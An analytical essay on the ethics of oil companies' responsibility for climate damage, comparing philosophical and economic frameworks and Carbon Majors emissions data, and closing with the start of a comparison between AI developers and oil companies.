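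In a true collective action problem, everyone involved would gain from a binding agreement. This describes drivers better than oil companies. Drivers might gain from a worldwide carbon tax, but a company that sells only oil would probably lose. One commenter compared oil companies to someone who sells guns in Hobbes's state of nature, where people without a government live in fear of each other. The gun seller did not create the danger, but wants it to continue and so obstructs any agreement to end it. The commenter concluded that the industry shares the public's guilt for emissions and is also guilty of making the problem harder to solve. That seems right about the companies that lobbied against carbon prices.

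Another commenter objected that a rich shareholder in an oil company would lose from emissions cuts that benefit a Senegalese farmer, so the two do not face a common problem. A respondent, evidently Heath, called climate change a "plain-vanilla negative externality/market failure problem". He conceded that regulating pollution often looks like a gain for some people and a loss for others, but appealed to Coase's idea that the parties would have agreed on a different outcome had they been able to bargain. In such a bargain, though, the farmer might have to pay the shareholder to emit less. Whether that would be fair depends on what rights each of them has, and calling this a collective action problem does not settle that question.

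Heath can consistently blame the public and argue for a duty to minimise externalities. Explaining why people fail to act does not excuse them, and in his 2023 book he applies the duty to anyone who trades, including drivers. An oil company therefore can't defend itself by pointing to its customers' guilt.

The two positions are still in some tension. On the blog, Heath mocks environmentalists who expect people to change once they understand the harm they do, yet in his business ethics he asks managers to give up profit for much the same reason. He can reply that he expects regulation to correct most market failures and wants managers to restrain themselves only where it doesn't. But regulation leaves most of the damage from carbon uncorrected, so his theory relies on voluntary restraint where he thinks it least likely.

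### Which producers the emissions come from

Heath also thinks that newspapers and academics exaggerate the role of private companies. Much of their writing on the subject uses the Carbon Majors database, which covers the largest private and state-owned producers of oil, gas, coal and cement. In *Highbrow climate misinformation*, Heath objects to a Guardian headline that attributed 71 percent of global emissions to 100 companies. He says most readers will assume that these are private corporations, but investor-owned companies accounted for less than half of those emissions. He worries that this mistake leads people to propose nationalising oil companies, although governments are particularly bad at shutting things down.

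The latest figures support him on ownership. InfluenceMap's *Carbon Majors 2024 Data Update* attributes 34.7 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2024 to 166 producers. Of these, 32 account for over half of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement, and the ten largest are all fully or mostly state-owned.

| Producers | Share of fossil fuel and cement CO2, 2024 | Share since 1750 |
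|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 53.4% | 31.0% |
| Investor-owned companies | 23.7% | 24.1% |
| States producing directly, mostly coal | 2.6% | 14.8% |
| Producers outside the database | About 20% | About 30% |

Saudi Aramco accounts for 4.28 percent of the 2024 total, compared with 1.58 percent for ExxonMobil. The five largest investor-owned companies together account for 5.5 percent, and the five largest state-owned ones for 18 percent. Headlines still tend to use the wording that Heath dislikes. One example is the Irish Examiner's *Only 32 fossil fuel firms account for half of world’s CO2 emissions*, although the article identifies Saudi Aramco as state-controlled immediately below the headline.

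Some weaker evidence supports Heath's worry about nationalisation. In 2024, emissions rose at 54 percent of the state-owned companies and fell at 57 percent of the investor-owned ones. But these figures cover only one year, and an investor-owned company's emissions figure also falls when it sells an oilfield, even if the buyer keeps producing oil there.

A small share of world emissions can still cause a large amount of damage, and that damage is no smaller because another company emits more. ExxonMobil emits less than Saudi Aramco, but its 1.58 percent share is 610 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Those emissions cause about $116 billion of damage at $190 a tonne, or $40 billion at the DICE figure of $66. Both estimates exceed the $25 billion that the company earned from oil and gas production that year.

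Richard Heede, who created the database, argues that producers bear substantial responsibility for this damage. About seven-eighths of the emissions he attributes to them come from their customers' use of the fuel (Heede, *The Evolution of Corporate Accountability for Climate Change*, 2022). He includes these emissions because the fuel does its damage when people use it as the producer intended. This distinguishes an oil company from a kitchen knife maker, since most people who buy a knife never hurt anyone with it.

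Heede's other main argument is that the industry knew of the danger. In 1959 the physicist Edward Teller told about 300 academics and oil executives that burning fossil fuels could warm the planet, melt the ice caps and raise sea levels. Heede adds that companies went on to invest in more production and fund campaigns against climate policy, and that they benefited from subsidies and lenient regulation. He agrees that consumers, airlines, power companies and governments share the responsibility.

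According to Heede, the companies do not dispute his basic figures, which come mostly from their own production reports. Some answer that they are only meeting their customers' demand for energy. But that demand depends on the price. In the tax example, customers want 100 million barrels a day at $80 but only 90.4 million at $128. Companies that sell the other 9.6 million barrels are meeting demand that exists only because the price leaves out the damage from emissions.

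### Tracing heat damage to one company

The climate scientists Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin went further in 2025 and estimated how much economic damage each producer's emissions had done through extreme heat. According to Insurance Journal (2025), they took a producer's emissions from the Carbon Majors database and simulated the climate with and without them thousands of times. They then estimated how the difference in global temperature affected heat waves in each region and how much economic damage this did there, and attributed that damage to the producer.

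Research reported in Axios' *New science on climate harms could boost litigation* (2025) found that emissions from 111 producers caused $28 trillion of losses from 1991 to 2020. ExxonMobil, Chevron and BP together account for $5.34 trillion of this. Insurance Journal's *World’s Biggest Companies Have Caused $28 Trillion in Climate Damage* (2025) reports that Saudi Aramco and Gazprom have the highest individual totals, at a little over $2 trillion each. Five producers account for $9 trillion, according to The New Lede's *$9 trillion in heat damages traced to 5 fossil fuel giants* (2025).

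These losses are relative to a world without the emissions, so they do not mean that the world economy shrank. Heath makes the same point about Bilal and Känzig's results, which he thinks journalists often misunderstand. The estimates for single companies are also very uncertain. Chevron's ranges from $791 billion to $3.6 trillion, according to Mingle in Dartmouth's alumni magazine.

Mankin considers the scientific case for holding companies liable "closed". CBS News quotes other climate scientists who are more cautious. Friederike Otto would like more research groups to try the approach, and Michael Mann thinks the true damage is probably far greater. The $28 trillion figure covers only heat and leaves out floods, droughts and hurricanes.

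Quilcaille and colleagues' *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* (2025) gives some independent support for the link between producers and heat, but not for the money values. The study covered 213 heatwaves and attributed about half of the increase in their intensity since 1850–1900 to emissions from 180 carbon majors. Fourteen producers contributed as much as the other 166 together. InfluenceMap adds that the emissions of any one of the 14 were enough to cause more than 50 heatwaves that would otherwise have been virtually impossible. This makes it hard to argue that a single large company's emissions are too small to matter.

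RealClearWire's opinion article *More climate litigation silliness masking from academia* (2025) objects that Callahan and Mankin ignore the benefits of fossil fuels, which it says far exceed both the damage and the companies' profits. That may well be true of fossil fuels as a whole, but it does not show that companies sold the right amount. The paper mill also does more good than harm overall, but its last 30 tonnes a day cost more than they are worth. The people hurt most by heat waves are also often not those who gained most from the fuel.

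The article also criticizes the study for relying on a counterfactual, a model of what would have happened otherwise. This is not a good objection in general, because every claim that one thing caused a loss involves some such comparison. The real difficulty with this counterfactual is that, in the simulated world without Chevron's emissions, nobody else sells the oil that Chevron would have sold. The $791 billion to $3.6 trillion is therefore an estimate of the damage done by emissions from Chevron's products, not of how much better off the world would have been without Chevron.

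### If one company stopped selling

Oil companies can use this difficulty to defend themselves with the replacement argument:

1. If one company stopped selling oil, other producers would sell the same amount in its place.
2. Customers would therefore burn as much oil as before, and the climate damage would be the same.
3. A company's sales are wrong on account of climate damage only if the damage would have been smaller without them.
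4. The company's sales are therefore not wrong on account of climate damage.

The first premise is false in an ordinary market. When a company withdraws a barrel, the price rises slightly. Other producers respond by supplying more, but buyers also respond by using less, and the two responses together have to make up for the missing barrel. The share that other producers replace, the offset rate, is

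offset rate = producers' response ÷ (producers' response + buyers' response),

where each response is the change in barrels per dollar of price. In the tax example, producers respond by 0.3 million barrels and buyers by 0.2 million, so the offset rate is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60 percent. It would reach 100 percent only if buyers did not respond to the price at all, or if other producers could supply unlimited oil without any rise in price.

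In *Impact of the Keystone XL pipeline on global oil markets and greenhouse gas emissions* (2014), Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus estimated that each extra barrel of Canadian oil reaching the market would raise world consumption by about 0.6 barrels. By the same reasoning, if someone withdrew a barrel, other producers would replace only about 40 percent of it. These figures depend on how strongly the model assumes producers and consumers respond to price. Over many years, producers can open new fields, which raises the share replaced, but drivers can also buy different cars, which lowers it. If OPEC pumped more to hold the price steady, it would replace the whole barrel, whereas if it kept to fixed quotas, its members would replace none of it.

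The argument that other sellers would replace a company's sales is much stronger for a company that only resells fuel. When the Dutch appeal court overturned the order against Shell, one of its reasons was that Shell could meet a target for its customers' emissions by giving up its trade in other producers' fuel. Other traders would take over that business, and customers would burn as much fuel as before. The Carbon Majors database avoids this problem by counting only the fuel each company produces itself.

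Partial replacement still weakens the duty on a company that acts alone. With an offset rate of 60 percent, leaving a barrel in the ground prevents 40 percent of its $82 of damage, or about $33. The replacement oil comes mainly from fields that only just cover their costs, so it costs about as much to produce as it sells for. The net benefit of leaving the barrel in the ground is then

(1 − offset rate) × damage − (price − production cost).

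The last bracket is the pre-tax profit the company gives up. At the December 2026 price of $91.63, the company should therefore sell a barrel only if producing it costs less than about $59.

| Offset rate | Damage prevented per barrel | Highest production cost at which selling is efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $82 | $10 |
| 40% | $49 | $42 |
| 60% | $33 | $59 |
| 90% | $8 | $83 |
| 100% | $0 | $92 |

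The first row applies to a company whose rivals show the same restraint, and the other rows apply to a company whose rivals do not. Many existing fields would pass the test at a moderate offset rate, but the most expensive ones would still fail. A field that costs $85 a barrel fails unless other producers would replace more than about 92 percent of its oil. The figures assume that the replacement oil is equally polluting. If it came from a producer that flares much more gas, the company would have a better case for selling its own.

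### Eriksson on links in a supply chain

Even if other producers fully replaced a company's sales, the argument would still need its third premise, that a company does wrong only if the damage would have been smaller without its sales. Eriksson (2019), in *Omitting to Emit*, gives a reason to reject this premise. He imagines one gunman shooting somebody while another stands ready to shoot if the first does not. The victim would have died either way, but the first gunman still caused the death.

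Eriksson explains this with an account of causation by the philosopher David Lewis, in which one event causes another if a chain of steps connects them and each step would not have happened without the one before. The first gunman pulls the trigger, the bullet flies and the victim dies. Once the bullet is in the air, the second gunman holds fire, so at that point the death depends on the bullet alone. No such chain leads from the second gunman to the death.

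Eriksson applies the same reasoning to markets. Suppose an airline adds a flight from London to New York for every 100 tickets it sells, and each flight emits about 166 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If 110 people want to fly and one of the first 100 stays at home, somebody else will take the seat. Eriksson still counts each of the 100 as a cause of the flight's emissions, because their bookings led the airline to add it. When a customer burns a barrel of oil, the company that supplied it is likewise a cause of the emissions, even if a competitor had another barrel ready.

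The third premise also has the odd consequence that if ExxonMobil and Chevron can each point to the other, neither does anything wrong, although their products together do enormous damage. Heath should reject the premise too, since he holds that other people's failure to meet their obligations does not cancel one's own. But he bases the obligation on efficiency, and one company's restraint does not improve efficiency if other producers completely offset it. Basing the obligation on a duty not to cause harm avoids this problem.

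Eriksson's account counts even a driver's grandparents among the causes of the driver's emissions. He accepts this, but argues that causing harm is blameworthy only under further conditions, including that the person knew enough and that avoiding the harm would not have been too demanding. He writes about individuals, and uses "company" only as shorthand for the people who work there. A cleaner at an oil company may make no difference to its emissions, but the executives who approve a new field almost certainly do.

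His account implies that the producer is still a cause of the emissions even though the driver freely chooses to burn the petrol. If the driver had left it in the tank, neither of them would have caused those emissions, but if the driver burns it, both of them do, along with the refiner and the filling station. Eriksson concludes that people at every stage who cause harm in this way have a duty to reduce their emissions or offset them.

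### Dividing the bill

Eriksson also denies that causes come in degrees. In his example, three people who weigh 95, 100 and 105 kilograms stand on a scale, and it shows 300. He thinks each is equally a cause of that reading, because it would have been different if any one of them had stepped off. This is a poor example, because it is obvious how much weight each person adds. But he is right about the supply chain of a barrel of oil. The well, the refinery and the driver are each necessary, and no measurement could show that the well contributed 40 percent of the emissions.

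Heede, in *The Arc of the Carbon Majors Work Bends Toward Fossil Fuel Company*, describes how he and Marco Grasso divided the cost of climate damage. They estimated that climate change would cost the world $99 trillion of output by 2050 and attributed about $70 trillion of this to fossil fuels. They assigned a third of the fossil fuel share, about $23 trillion, to each of three groups: producers, consumers and policy makers. The 20 largest producers would owe $5.4 trillion.

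Schleussner and colleagues used the same equal split in *Carbon majors' trillion dollar damages* (2023). They valued each tonne at $185 and calculated that 25 oil and gas companies' one-third share of the damage from 1985 to 2018 was about $20 trillion. The companies' financial gains over the same period were about $30 trillion, so they could have paid their share and kept a profit. That conclusion depends on the split, because the full damage would be about $60 trillion, twice what the companies gained.

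An equal split among producers, customers and states does not measure what each group caused, though it may be a reasonable compromise when nobody has a better proposal. A better division would have to consider who knew about the damage, who profited from it and who could have prevented it most easily. By these criteria, ExxonMobil should pay more per barrel than a small producer that never employed a climate scientist, and a government that owns its oil company should pay both as a producer and as a policy maker.

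## Verdicts based on harm, benefit and justice

Several philosophers hold that a company can have duties based on what it knew, what it earned and what it could have prevented, and that these duties don't depend on efficiency. On these views, an oil company can do wrong by selling a barrel even if the barrel is worth its full cost, and it can owe money for barrels it sold decades ago.

### The duty not to inflict avoidable harm

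The philosopher Henry Shue (2017), in *Responsible for what?*, starts from the ordinary principle that people must not inflict avoidable harm. A person can cause harm without violating this principle. If C trips B on an escalator and B knocks A down, B helped cause A's fall, but only C is to blame. The first oil companies were in B's position, because hardly anyone understood what carbon dioxide would do.

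Shue thinks this excuse expired in the 1960s. In 1965 the US president told Congress that burning fossil fuels was changing the atmosphere, and in 1978 an Exxon scientist wrote that hard decisions about energy might become critical within five to ten years. The companies could not simply have stopped selling oil, since whole economies ran on it. That necessity excused the harm for a while, provided that the companies worked hard to make the harm unnecessary. They could have modified the product by capturing its emissions, or developed a substitute. They also had to stop exploring for more oil than anyone could safely burn.

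Shue doesn't count the profit a company gives up as a reason against this duty, because it is a duty to refrain from something. If he did, every duty not to harm would look like an expensive duty to help. On Heath's view, with an internal carbon price of $190 a tonne, a barrel that costs $8 to produce passes the test at the December 2026 oil price, and the company need do nothing more about it. On Shue's view, the company must still be working to make that barrel unnecessary.

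Heath's duty also allows a company to shrink its oil business and leave clean energy to others, whereas Shue says the duty includes research into alternatives. But the research requirement follows only for a company that keeps selling oil and needs necessity as an excuse. A company that winds down and returns the money to its shareholders has stopped contributing to the harm, which is all that a duty to refrain requires.

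Like Endörfer and Larue's harm rule, the principle doesn't require anyone to calculate the efficient amount of pollution, but someone must still judge which harms are avoidable. The world could avoid nearly all further harm from oil by giving it up tomorrow, so calling a harm unavoidable really means that avoiding it would require too great a sacrifice. Shue offers no way to measure how great a sacrifice is too great. He hardly needs one for drilling in the Arctic, but for an existing field that supplies a poor country, "as rapidly as possible" could mean five years or thirty.

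Companies that violate the duty acquire a second one, which Shue sums up as "clean up your own mess". They must help pay for adaptation and losses in proportion to their knowing contribution, and stop funding groups that spread misinformation about climate science. Shue thinks that lobbying for a rising carbon tax would go beyond both duties, but that a socially responsible company would do it.

### Whether companies can have such duties

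In *Why Business Firms Have Moral Obligations to Mitigate Climate Change*, Schwenkenbecher (2018) answers three arguments that might be made in a company's defence: that the company isn't a moral agent, that it has duties only to its shareholders, and that nothing it does makes a difference to the climate.

She follows the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit on agency. They hold a group responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and get evidence about the options, and controls which it takes. A company has no mind of its own, but its members can put moral questions on its agenda. A board that can discuss whether a new field would be profitable can also discuss whether developing it would be wrong. In *Corporations’ Duties in a Changing Climate*, Collins responds to the worry that companies exist only to make money. A company must by definition aim to make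 a profit, but the definition doesn't require it to make the largest profit possible or to have no other aims.

As for shareholders, Schwenkenbecher argues that business couldn't operate unless most people in it were honest and kept their promises, so it makes little sense to exempt companies from ordinary morality. Shue makes the sharper point that a duty to maximise one thing leaves no room for any other duty. Friedman could reply that managers should maximise profit within limits. He would then have to explain why those limits forbid fraud but not serious harm to strangers.

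Schwenkenbecher's answer on making a difference is less secure. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that people can have a duty to join a collective effort even if no single contribution has a noticeable effect, provided that each believes enough others will join. Oil companies generally believe that their rivals won't. Schwenkenbecher therefore requires only that others are likely to act once the company does. This helps with famous companies whose example might spread, but she concedes that an agent with no influence may have no obligation on this account. BP's large American rivals never followed its example when it promised in 2020 to cut output.

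A large oil company's duty doesn't depend on such a delicate argument. Even if other producers replaced 60 percent of ExxonMobil's output, the company's withdrawal would prevent about 244 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year.

Schwenkenbecher holds that more important duties can override the duty to cut emissions. She argues that many companies could, for example, save energy, buy renewable power and encourage employees to use public transport without excessive cost. An oil company could do all of this and still sell as much oil as before. She shows that such a company has a duty to cut emissions, but does little to establish how large that duty is.

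### Ability, benefit and blame

Collins argues for a much larger duty. She thinks a company must cut its present emissions and offset its past ones if it can do something significant about climate change, benefits from climate injustice, or has culpably caused climate change. These grounds add up, so if all three apply to a company, its duty can require large sacrifices and is not easily outweighed by other duties.

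Her case about ability depends on the difference between acts and policies. A driver decides on one trip at a time, and a single trip does very little harm, whereas a company decides on plans that determine in advance what happens to millions of barrels. A company is also far larger than a driver. Saudi Aramco's emissions in 2010 were 1.55 billion tonnes, as much as 50 million people would produce if each emitted 30 tonnes a year, the top of the range Collins gives for Australians.

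The argument from benefit depends on companies benefiting from an injustice. Collins defines an injustice as a failure to perform a duty that is owed to someone with a right to it and that third parties may enforce. Governments owe it to their younger citizens to regulate emissions, and they have mostly failed to do so. Companies profit from this failure, so they must stop taking the benefit and hand over what they have already received, even if they are not to blame for the failure.

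Collins's argument therefore applies even to a small producer that never lobbied or misled anyone. Bowie would ask that producer only to obey the law. Heath could tell it to leave some oil in the ground from now on, but he has no efficiency-based reason to take back last year's profit. A weakness of Collins's argument is that she says only that governments "perhaps" owe regulation to young people in other countries. If they don't, most victims of climate change are owed nothing under this part of her theory.

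Collins blames companies from around 1986, when they could no longer plausibly deny that they knew, or should have known, what emissions do. Half of the carbon majors' traced emissions since the Industrial Revolution came after that date. She doesn't think consumers are more to blame than anyone else in the supply chain, because they live in societies that make fossil fuels very hard to avoid. The largest companies were also partly constrained, but they had the money, technology and market position to push in another direction.

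Causing damage, benefiting from it and being able to pay for it may not add up to a larger debt than one of these grounds would create alone. ExxonMobil can pay because it profited from the same sales that caused the damage. A thief who still has the $100 he stole owes only $100, even though he caused the loss, benefits from it and can afford to repay it. The grounds are more useful as substitutes. A company that shows it didn't know about the damage may still have to give up the benefit, and one that has lost the money may still be to blame.

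Collins also says that a company's duty gives its employees and shareholders duties to use their roles to help it comply. A shareholder should vote for directors who will cut emissions, and even someone who reads customers' meters can raise the subject with a manager. Heath's theory, by contrast, is mainly about managers.

### Giving back the profits

In *Climate Justice from Theory to Practice*, Grasso (2023) argues that oil companies have a duty of reparation for past harm and a duty of decarbonisation to prevent more. He holds that they have both duties because they caused a large share of emissions, knew the danger, could have changed course, in many cases obstructed climate policy, and grew rich.

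Reparation normally means compensating the victims, but nobody can trace a particular tonne of carbon dioxide to a particular victim. Grasso therefore prefers disgorgement, in which wrongdoers give up their gains and nobody has to work out who lost what. His precedent is the postwar sale of art that the Nazis had stolen from Jewish families who left no heirs. The proceeds went into a fund for Holocaust survivors. Under his proposal, oil companies would pay their profits since 1992 into a fund for the people most vulnerable to climate change. He would also let the fund support workers who lose their jobs in the transition away from fossil fuels, partly to make the scheme more acceptable.

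How much the companies would owe depends heavily on whether the amount is based on their profits or on the damage. The $5.4 trillion that Grasso and Heede assigned to the largest producers comes to about $209 billion a year from 2025 to 2050. ExxonMobil's share is roughly $18 billion a year, less than it earned from production in 2024. Disgorgement would cost far more, since Schleussner and colleagues put the gains of 25 companies at about $30 trillion. Most companies would have to hand over more than they are now worth if they gave up all their profits since 1992.

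Much of that money is also no longer in the company. Shareholders received it as dividends, and many have since sold their shares to pension funds and other buyers who never benefited from it. One can reply that the company is the same agent that did the wrong, and that people who buy a company take on its debts. This seems right for debts a buyer could have foreseen. But it is hard to believe that a pension fund that invested in 1995 should have expected to lose everything, so the damage-based figure is easier to defend.

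The duty of decarbonisation requires a company to cut the emissions from its operations and products to zero over several decades. The companies with the largest cumulative emissions would cut fastest. An efficient plan would often do the opposite. Saudi Aramco has among the largest cumulative emissions of any company, but its oil is also among the cheapest to extract. If it cut first, more expensive fields elsewhere would stay open, and the world would pay more for the same reduction. Grasso considers the extra cost justified because it puts the burden on those who did the most harm.

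He admits that the two duties he sets out can conflict. A company that closed at once would do no more harm, but it would have no money to compensate its victims. He therefore favours keeping oil companies in business long enough to pay, which awkwardly gives the victims an interest in the industry doing well for a few more decades.

### When governments do not redistribute

Heath can accept that some of these people deserve help but leave governments to provide it. The philosopher Abraham Singer accepts this division of labour between markets and governments but points out that both fail in practice. He argues that Heath's reasoning about market failures also implies that companies should not profit from "justice failures", where actual welfare states fall short of the equality they ought to secure. He excludes shortfalls that could be fixed only by making everyone poorer.

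Singer developed the argument for inequalities within a society, but it is particularly strong for climate damage. A farmer in Bangladesh who loses a harvest to drought has no claim on the American or Saudi treasury, and no world government exists to tax those who gain on his behalf. Heath's assurance that governments can redistribute therefore does little to help him. An oil company that passes the carbon price test on every barrel would still profit from damage to people whom nobody compensates.

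Singer's rule leaves a company with a difficult choice when efficiency and equality conflict. Selling diesel cheaply in a poor country may reduce inequality there while adding to warming, and Singer does not say how to weigh the two. The rule could also make managers responsible for nearly every injustice in the world. It is most plausible where the company profits from the injustice, as it does when people who cannot vote on a carbon tax suffer the damage.

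### The power to impose a cost

The political theorist Alyssa Battistoni thinks it is a mistake to treat climate change as a missing price. In *In the Shadow of Commodification*, Battistoni argues that things without a price are everywhere in capitalism, from housework to the forests that keep the planet habitable, whereas economists describe externalities as exceptions. Battistoni thinks we need to explain who has the power to leave a cost unpaid.

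Battistoni argues in *Injury to Buildings and Vegetables* (2025) that whoever controls production also controls what it produces by accident. When the owners of a factory decide what to make, they also decide what smoke the neighbours will breathe. Friedrich Engels called deaths caused in this way "social murder". Battistoni disagrees because the owners don't set out to injure anyone, though she adds that people can knowingly cause harm they don't intend. In her view, the ability to impose pollution is part of class rule, and the neighbours are less free because they cannot refuse it. Political philosophers call this kind of subjection domination, and her chapter in Cordelli and Lane's *Climate change* (2026) is titled "Domination in the age of the externality".

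Suppose the paper mill pays the fishery $30 for every tonne of paper it makes. The fishery loses no money and the outcome is efficient. But if the mill alone decides how much waste to release and how much to pay, it still has unchecked power over the fishery. One remedy is to give the fishery a right to refuse. Giving everyone on Earth a similar veto over carbon dioxide would end all emissions, including those from ambulances, so the decision would have to be collective.

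The legal scholar Madison Condon agrees that people should have democratic control over companies' investments. But while Battistoni blames the capitalist system, Condon's *Is Climate Change an Externality?* suggests treating climate change as a moral harm and holding particular companies responsible through nuisance suits or even homicide charges. Condon also objects to looking for an optimal amount of pollution. When Congress passed the Clean Air Act in 1970, it told regulators to protect public health and gave little weight to the cost. Cleaning up car exhausts then looked expensive enough to ruin the industry. Carmakers developed the catalytic converter because they faced closure without it, and the cost became manageable.

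A good objection to the internal carbon price is that a company asking whether a barrel is worth its full cost takes the alternatives to oil as given, although their price depends partly on what companies have chosen to invest in. However, the catalytic converter is a favourable example for this objection, because carmakers could bolt it on to an existing product. Nobody has found a similar part that removes carbon dioxide from a petrol car's exhaust.

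Ownership raises a further difficulty for both writers. State-owned companies account for over half of the world's fossil fuel and cement emissions, so private capital is not the only source of the power that Battistoni describes. Democratic control doesn't reliably restrain that power, because a democracy can dominate outsiders much as a company can, unless they have some say in its decisions. Norwegian voters elect the government that controls Equinor, but the people whom Norwegian oil harms most have no vote in Norway.

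Battistoni describes her book as a critique and offers no programme. Her view gives an oil company little direct guidance, because no company can hand over a power that only new institutions could exercise. But it implies that opposing efforts to create those institutions is worse than merely selling oil.

### The benefits of fossil fuels

All of these verdicts start from the harm that oil does. In *The Moral Case for Fossil Fuels* (2014), the energy writer Alex Epstein argues that this harm is at most half of what should be considered. He judges energy sources by whether they help people to live well, and says that no other source has provided so much cheap and reliable energy to so many people. Fuel powers the tractors, hospitals, air conditioners and storm warning systems that protect people from the weather. He cites a 98 percent fall in deaths from climate-related disasters over about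 80 years, while emissions rose sharply. In his view, fossil fuels have made a dangerous climate safer, and the world should use more of them.

The best evidence for Epstein comes from the poorest countries. About two billion people still cook with wood, charcoal or dung, and the smoke kills roughly three million people a year. Bottled gas is a fossil fuel, and a family that switches to it is much better off. A rule that stopped companies from selling it would do far more harm than it prevented.

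The 98 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A few enormous famines and floods dominate the early records, and the data miss most deaths from heat. People have also become better at surviving disasters, partly because of roads, weather satellites and food aid. Some of this depended on fossil fuels, but that doesn't show the warming was harmless, because deaths might have fallen further without the warming.

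R. Edward Freeman, the best-known advocate of managing companies for everyone they affect, asks of every company "for whose benefit and at whose expense" it is run, as Schwenkenbecher quotes him. The question also works as a reply to Epstein, who adds up benefits and harms across humanity. That total can be large and positive while some people are losing, because a cheap flight for someone in Texas does nothing for a farmer in Bangladesh. Freeman also argues that when companies answer only to shareholders, nobody looks after shared resources such as clean air, and everyone ends up worse off.

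Epstein's argument justifies selling cooking gas in Malawi, and it may justify most of the oil the world has burned. But neither it nor the similar objection to Callahan and Mankin's study shows that the least valuable barrels do more good than harm.

### Removing the externality without sacrifice

Freeman's question is just as hard to answer for a carbon price, which is efficient but leaves some people worse off. In the earlier example of an $80 tax, the world burns 9.6 million fewer barrels a day. If each barrel does $80 of damage, the gains and losses are as follows.

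| Group | Gain or loss per day |
|---|---|
| Buyers of oil | −$4,570 million |
| Producers of oil | −$3,046 million |
| Governments | +$7,232 million |
| People spared the damage | +$768 million |
| Total | +$384 million |

The tax makes the world $384 million a day better off in total, but buyers and producers lose twenty times that amount. Even if governments paid all the revenue back to them, buyers and producers would still be $384 million a day worse off. Only the people spared the damage gain enough to cover this remaining loss, and most of them live in the future. Without transfers, a carbon price meets the Kaldor-Hicks standard of efficiency, but it does not leave everybody at least as well off as before.

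The philosopher John Broome showed in *Climate Matters* (2012) how future generations could fund cuts in emissions. Because the present outcome is inefficient, it must be possible to improve on it without anyone making a sacrifice. People today leave their descendants roads, factories and other capital as well as a warmer climate. They could cut emissions and leave less capital, keeping their own standard of living the same.

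Suppose people spend $100 on cutting emissions, which spares their descendants $500 of damage in 50 years. To pay for it, they invest $100 less in other things. At a return of 3 percent a year, that $100 would have grown to $438, so the descendants are $62 better off. At 4 percent it would have grown to $711, and they would have preferred the money. The descendants benefit only when cutting emissions is a better investment than the ones it replaces.

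Broome doesn't think this is the best policy, because the world would do better if people today made some sacrifice, and because it is unjust for victims to pay emitters to stop harming them. But he thinks that governments have failed to agree largely because they were asking their voters for sacrifices, and that an imperfect deal would be much better than none. He and the economist Duncan Foley later proposed a World Climate Bank that would borrow against the future to pay for the transition.

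Broome's proposal shows that knowing a policy is efficient does little to establish whether it is just. His scheme could pay an oil company to leave its oil in the ground, while Grasso would make the same company pay for the oil it has already sold, yet the two policies could lead to the same emissions. Broome's scheme would also need transfers among future people if nobody is to lose, because the people who inherit fewer factories may live in Germany while the people who escape floods may live in Pakistan.

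### Richer descendants

Heath doubts that the present generation owes the future as much as most climate ethicists suppose. In *Philosophical Foundations of Climate Change Policy* (2021), he argues that standard projections show future people much richer than people today, even after allowing for climate damage, whereas climate ethicists tend to picture them as victims of a ruined world. The activity that warms the planet also produces the capital and knowledge that make future people rich, so a flat prohibition on harming them would rule out much of what benefits them. Heath therefore sees climate policy as a trade-off between growth and damage, and holds that the right response is a carbon price that reflects the damage.

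If income per person grows by 2 percent a year, it will be 4.4 times as high in 75 years. Bilal and Känzig's estimate implies that two more degrees of warming would reduce output by roughly 40 percent, which would still leave people about 2.6 times as rich as today. Heath's claim about the average person is plausible on any estimate in this range, as long as the growth continues.

However, averages don't show the losses of the people with the strongest complaint, such as a family in the Sahel whose land has dried out. Growth in China does not compensate them. Heath can answer that poor countries have the most to gain from growth and that rich countries cope better with bad weather, which is also the sound part of Epstein's argument. But the poorest countries have often grown more slowly than economists projected, and they are among the most exposed to heat and drought.

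It also matters whether the harm was necessary for the benefit. If the paper mill built a road that the fishery uses, that would not give it the right to kill $30 worth of fish with every tonne of paper. The mill could cite the road in its defence only if it couldn't have built the road without the waste. Emissions that cost more than they are worth make the future poorer, so growth cannot excuse them. Heath agrees, which is why he supports a carbon price. He and Shue disagree about emissions that are worth at least what they cost. Shue objects to leaving future people an energy system that goes on harming them, however rich they are.

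The projections may be wrong. If warming caused farming to collapse or led to widespread war, future people could be poorer than people today, and Heath's main premise would fail. Most economists think this is unlikely. But expected harm is the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability, so even an unlikely disaster can justify a much higher carbon price than the average projection does.

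### The verdicts compared

The table applies each view to a large oil company that has known about warming for decades. Singer and Epstein do not discuss all three acts, so some entries extend their reasoning.

| Framework | Selling fuel | Expanding production | Refusing compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit within the law | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible unless a court orders payment |
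| Market failures approach | Wrong if the price does not cover cost and damage | Wrong for high-cost fields | Not wrong on grounds of efficiency |
| No avoidable harm | Excusable only while necessary | Wrong | Wrong |
| Ability, benefit and blame | Must fall sharply | Wrong | Wrong, even for a blameless beneficiary |
| Reparation and decarbonisation | Must fall to zero over decades | Wrong | Wrong |
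| Justice failure | Wrong if the profit depends on injustice | Wrong if it deepens injustice | Hard to defend while governments pay nothing |
| Domination | Not for the company alone to decide | Not for the company alone to decide | Wrong, but paying would not end the domination |
| Benefits outweigh harms | Good | Good | Permissible |

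## Which verdicts on oil companies apply to AI developers

Most of the verdicts on oil companies rest on facts that could also be true of other industries: a company knowingly harms outsiders, profits from doing so and pays for little of the damage. The same may be true of AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. In their case the harm is mainly a risk. Several of their own leaders say that future models could kill enormous numbers of people.

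### Published comparisons

The blogger Scott Alexander made the best-known comparison between AI developers and oil companies in 2023, after OpenAI promised to become more careful as its models approached human ability. Alexander asked readers to imagine ExxonMobil promising to do what environmentalists wanted once climate change became a real threat. An environmentalist might welcome the promise but wonder who would decide when that point had come and whether it had already passed. In the comments on Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, one reader called the AI companies the real danger, and another agreed and endorsed the analogy.

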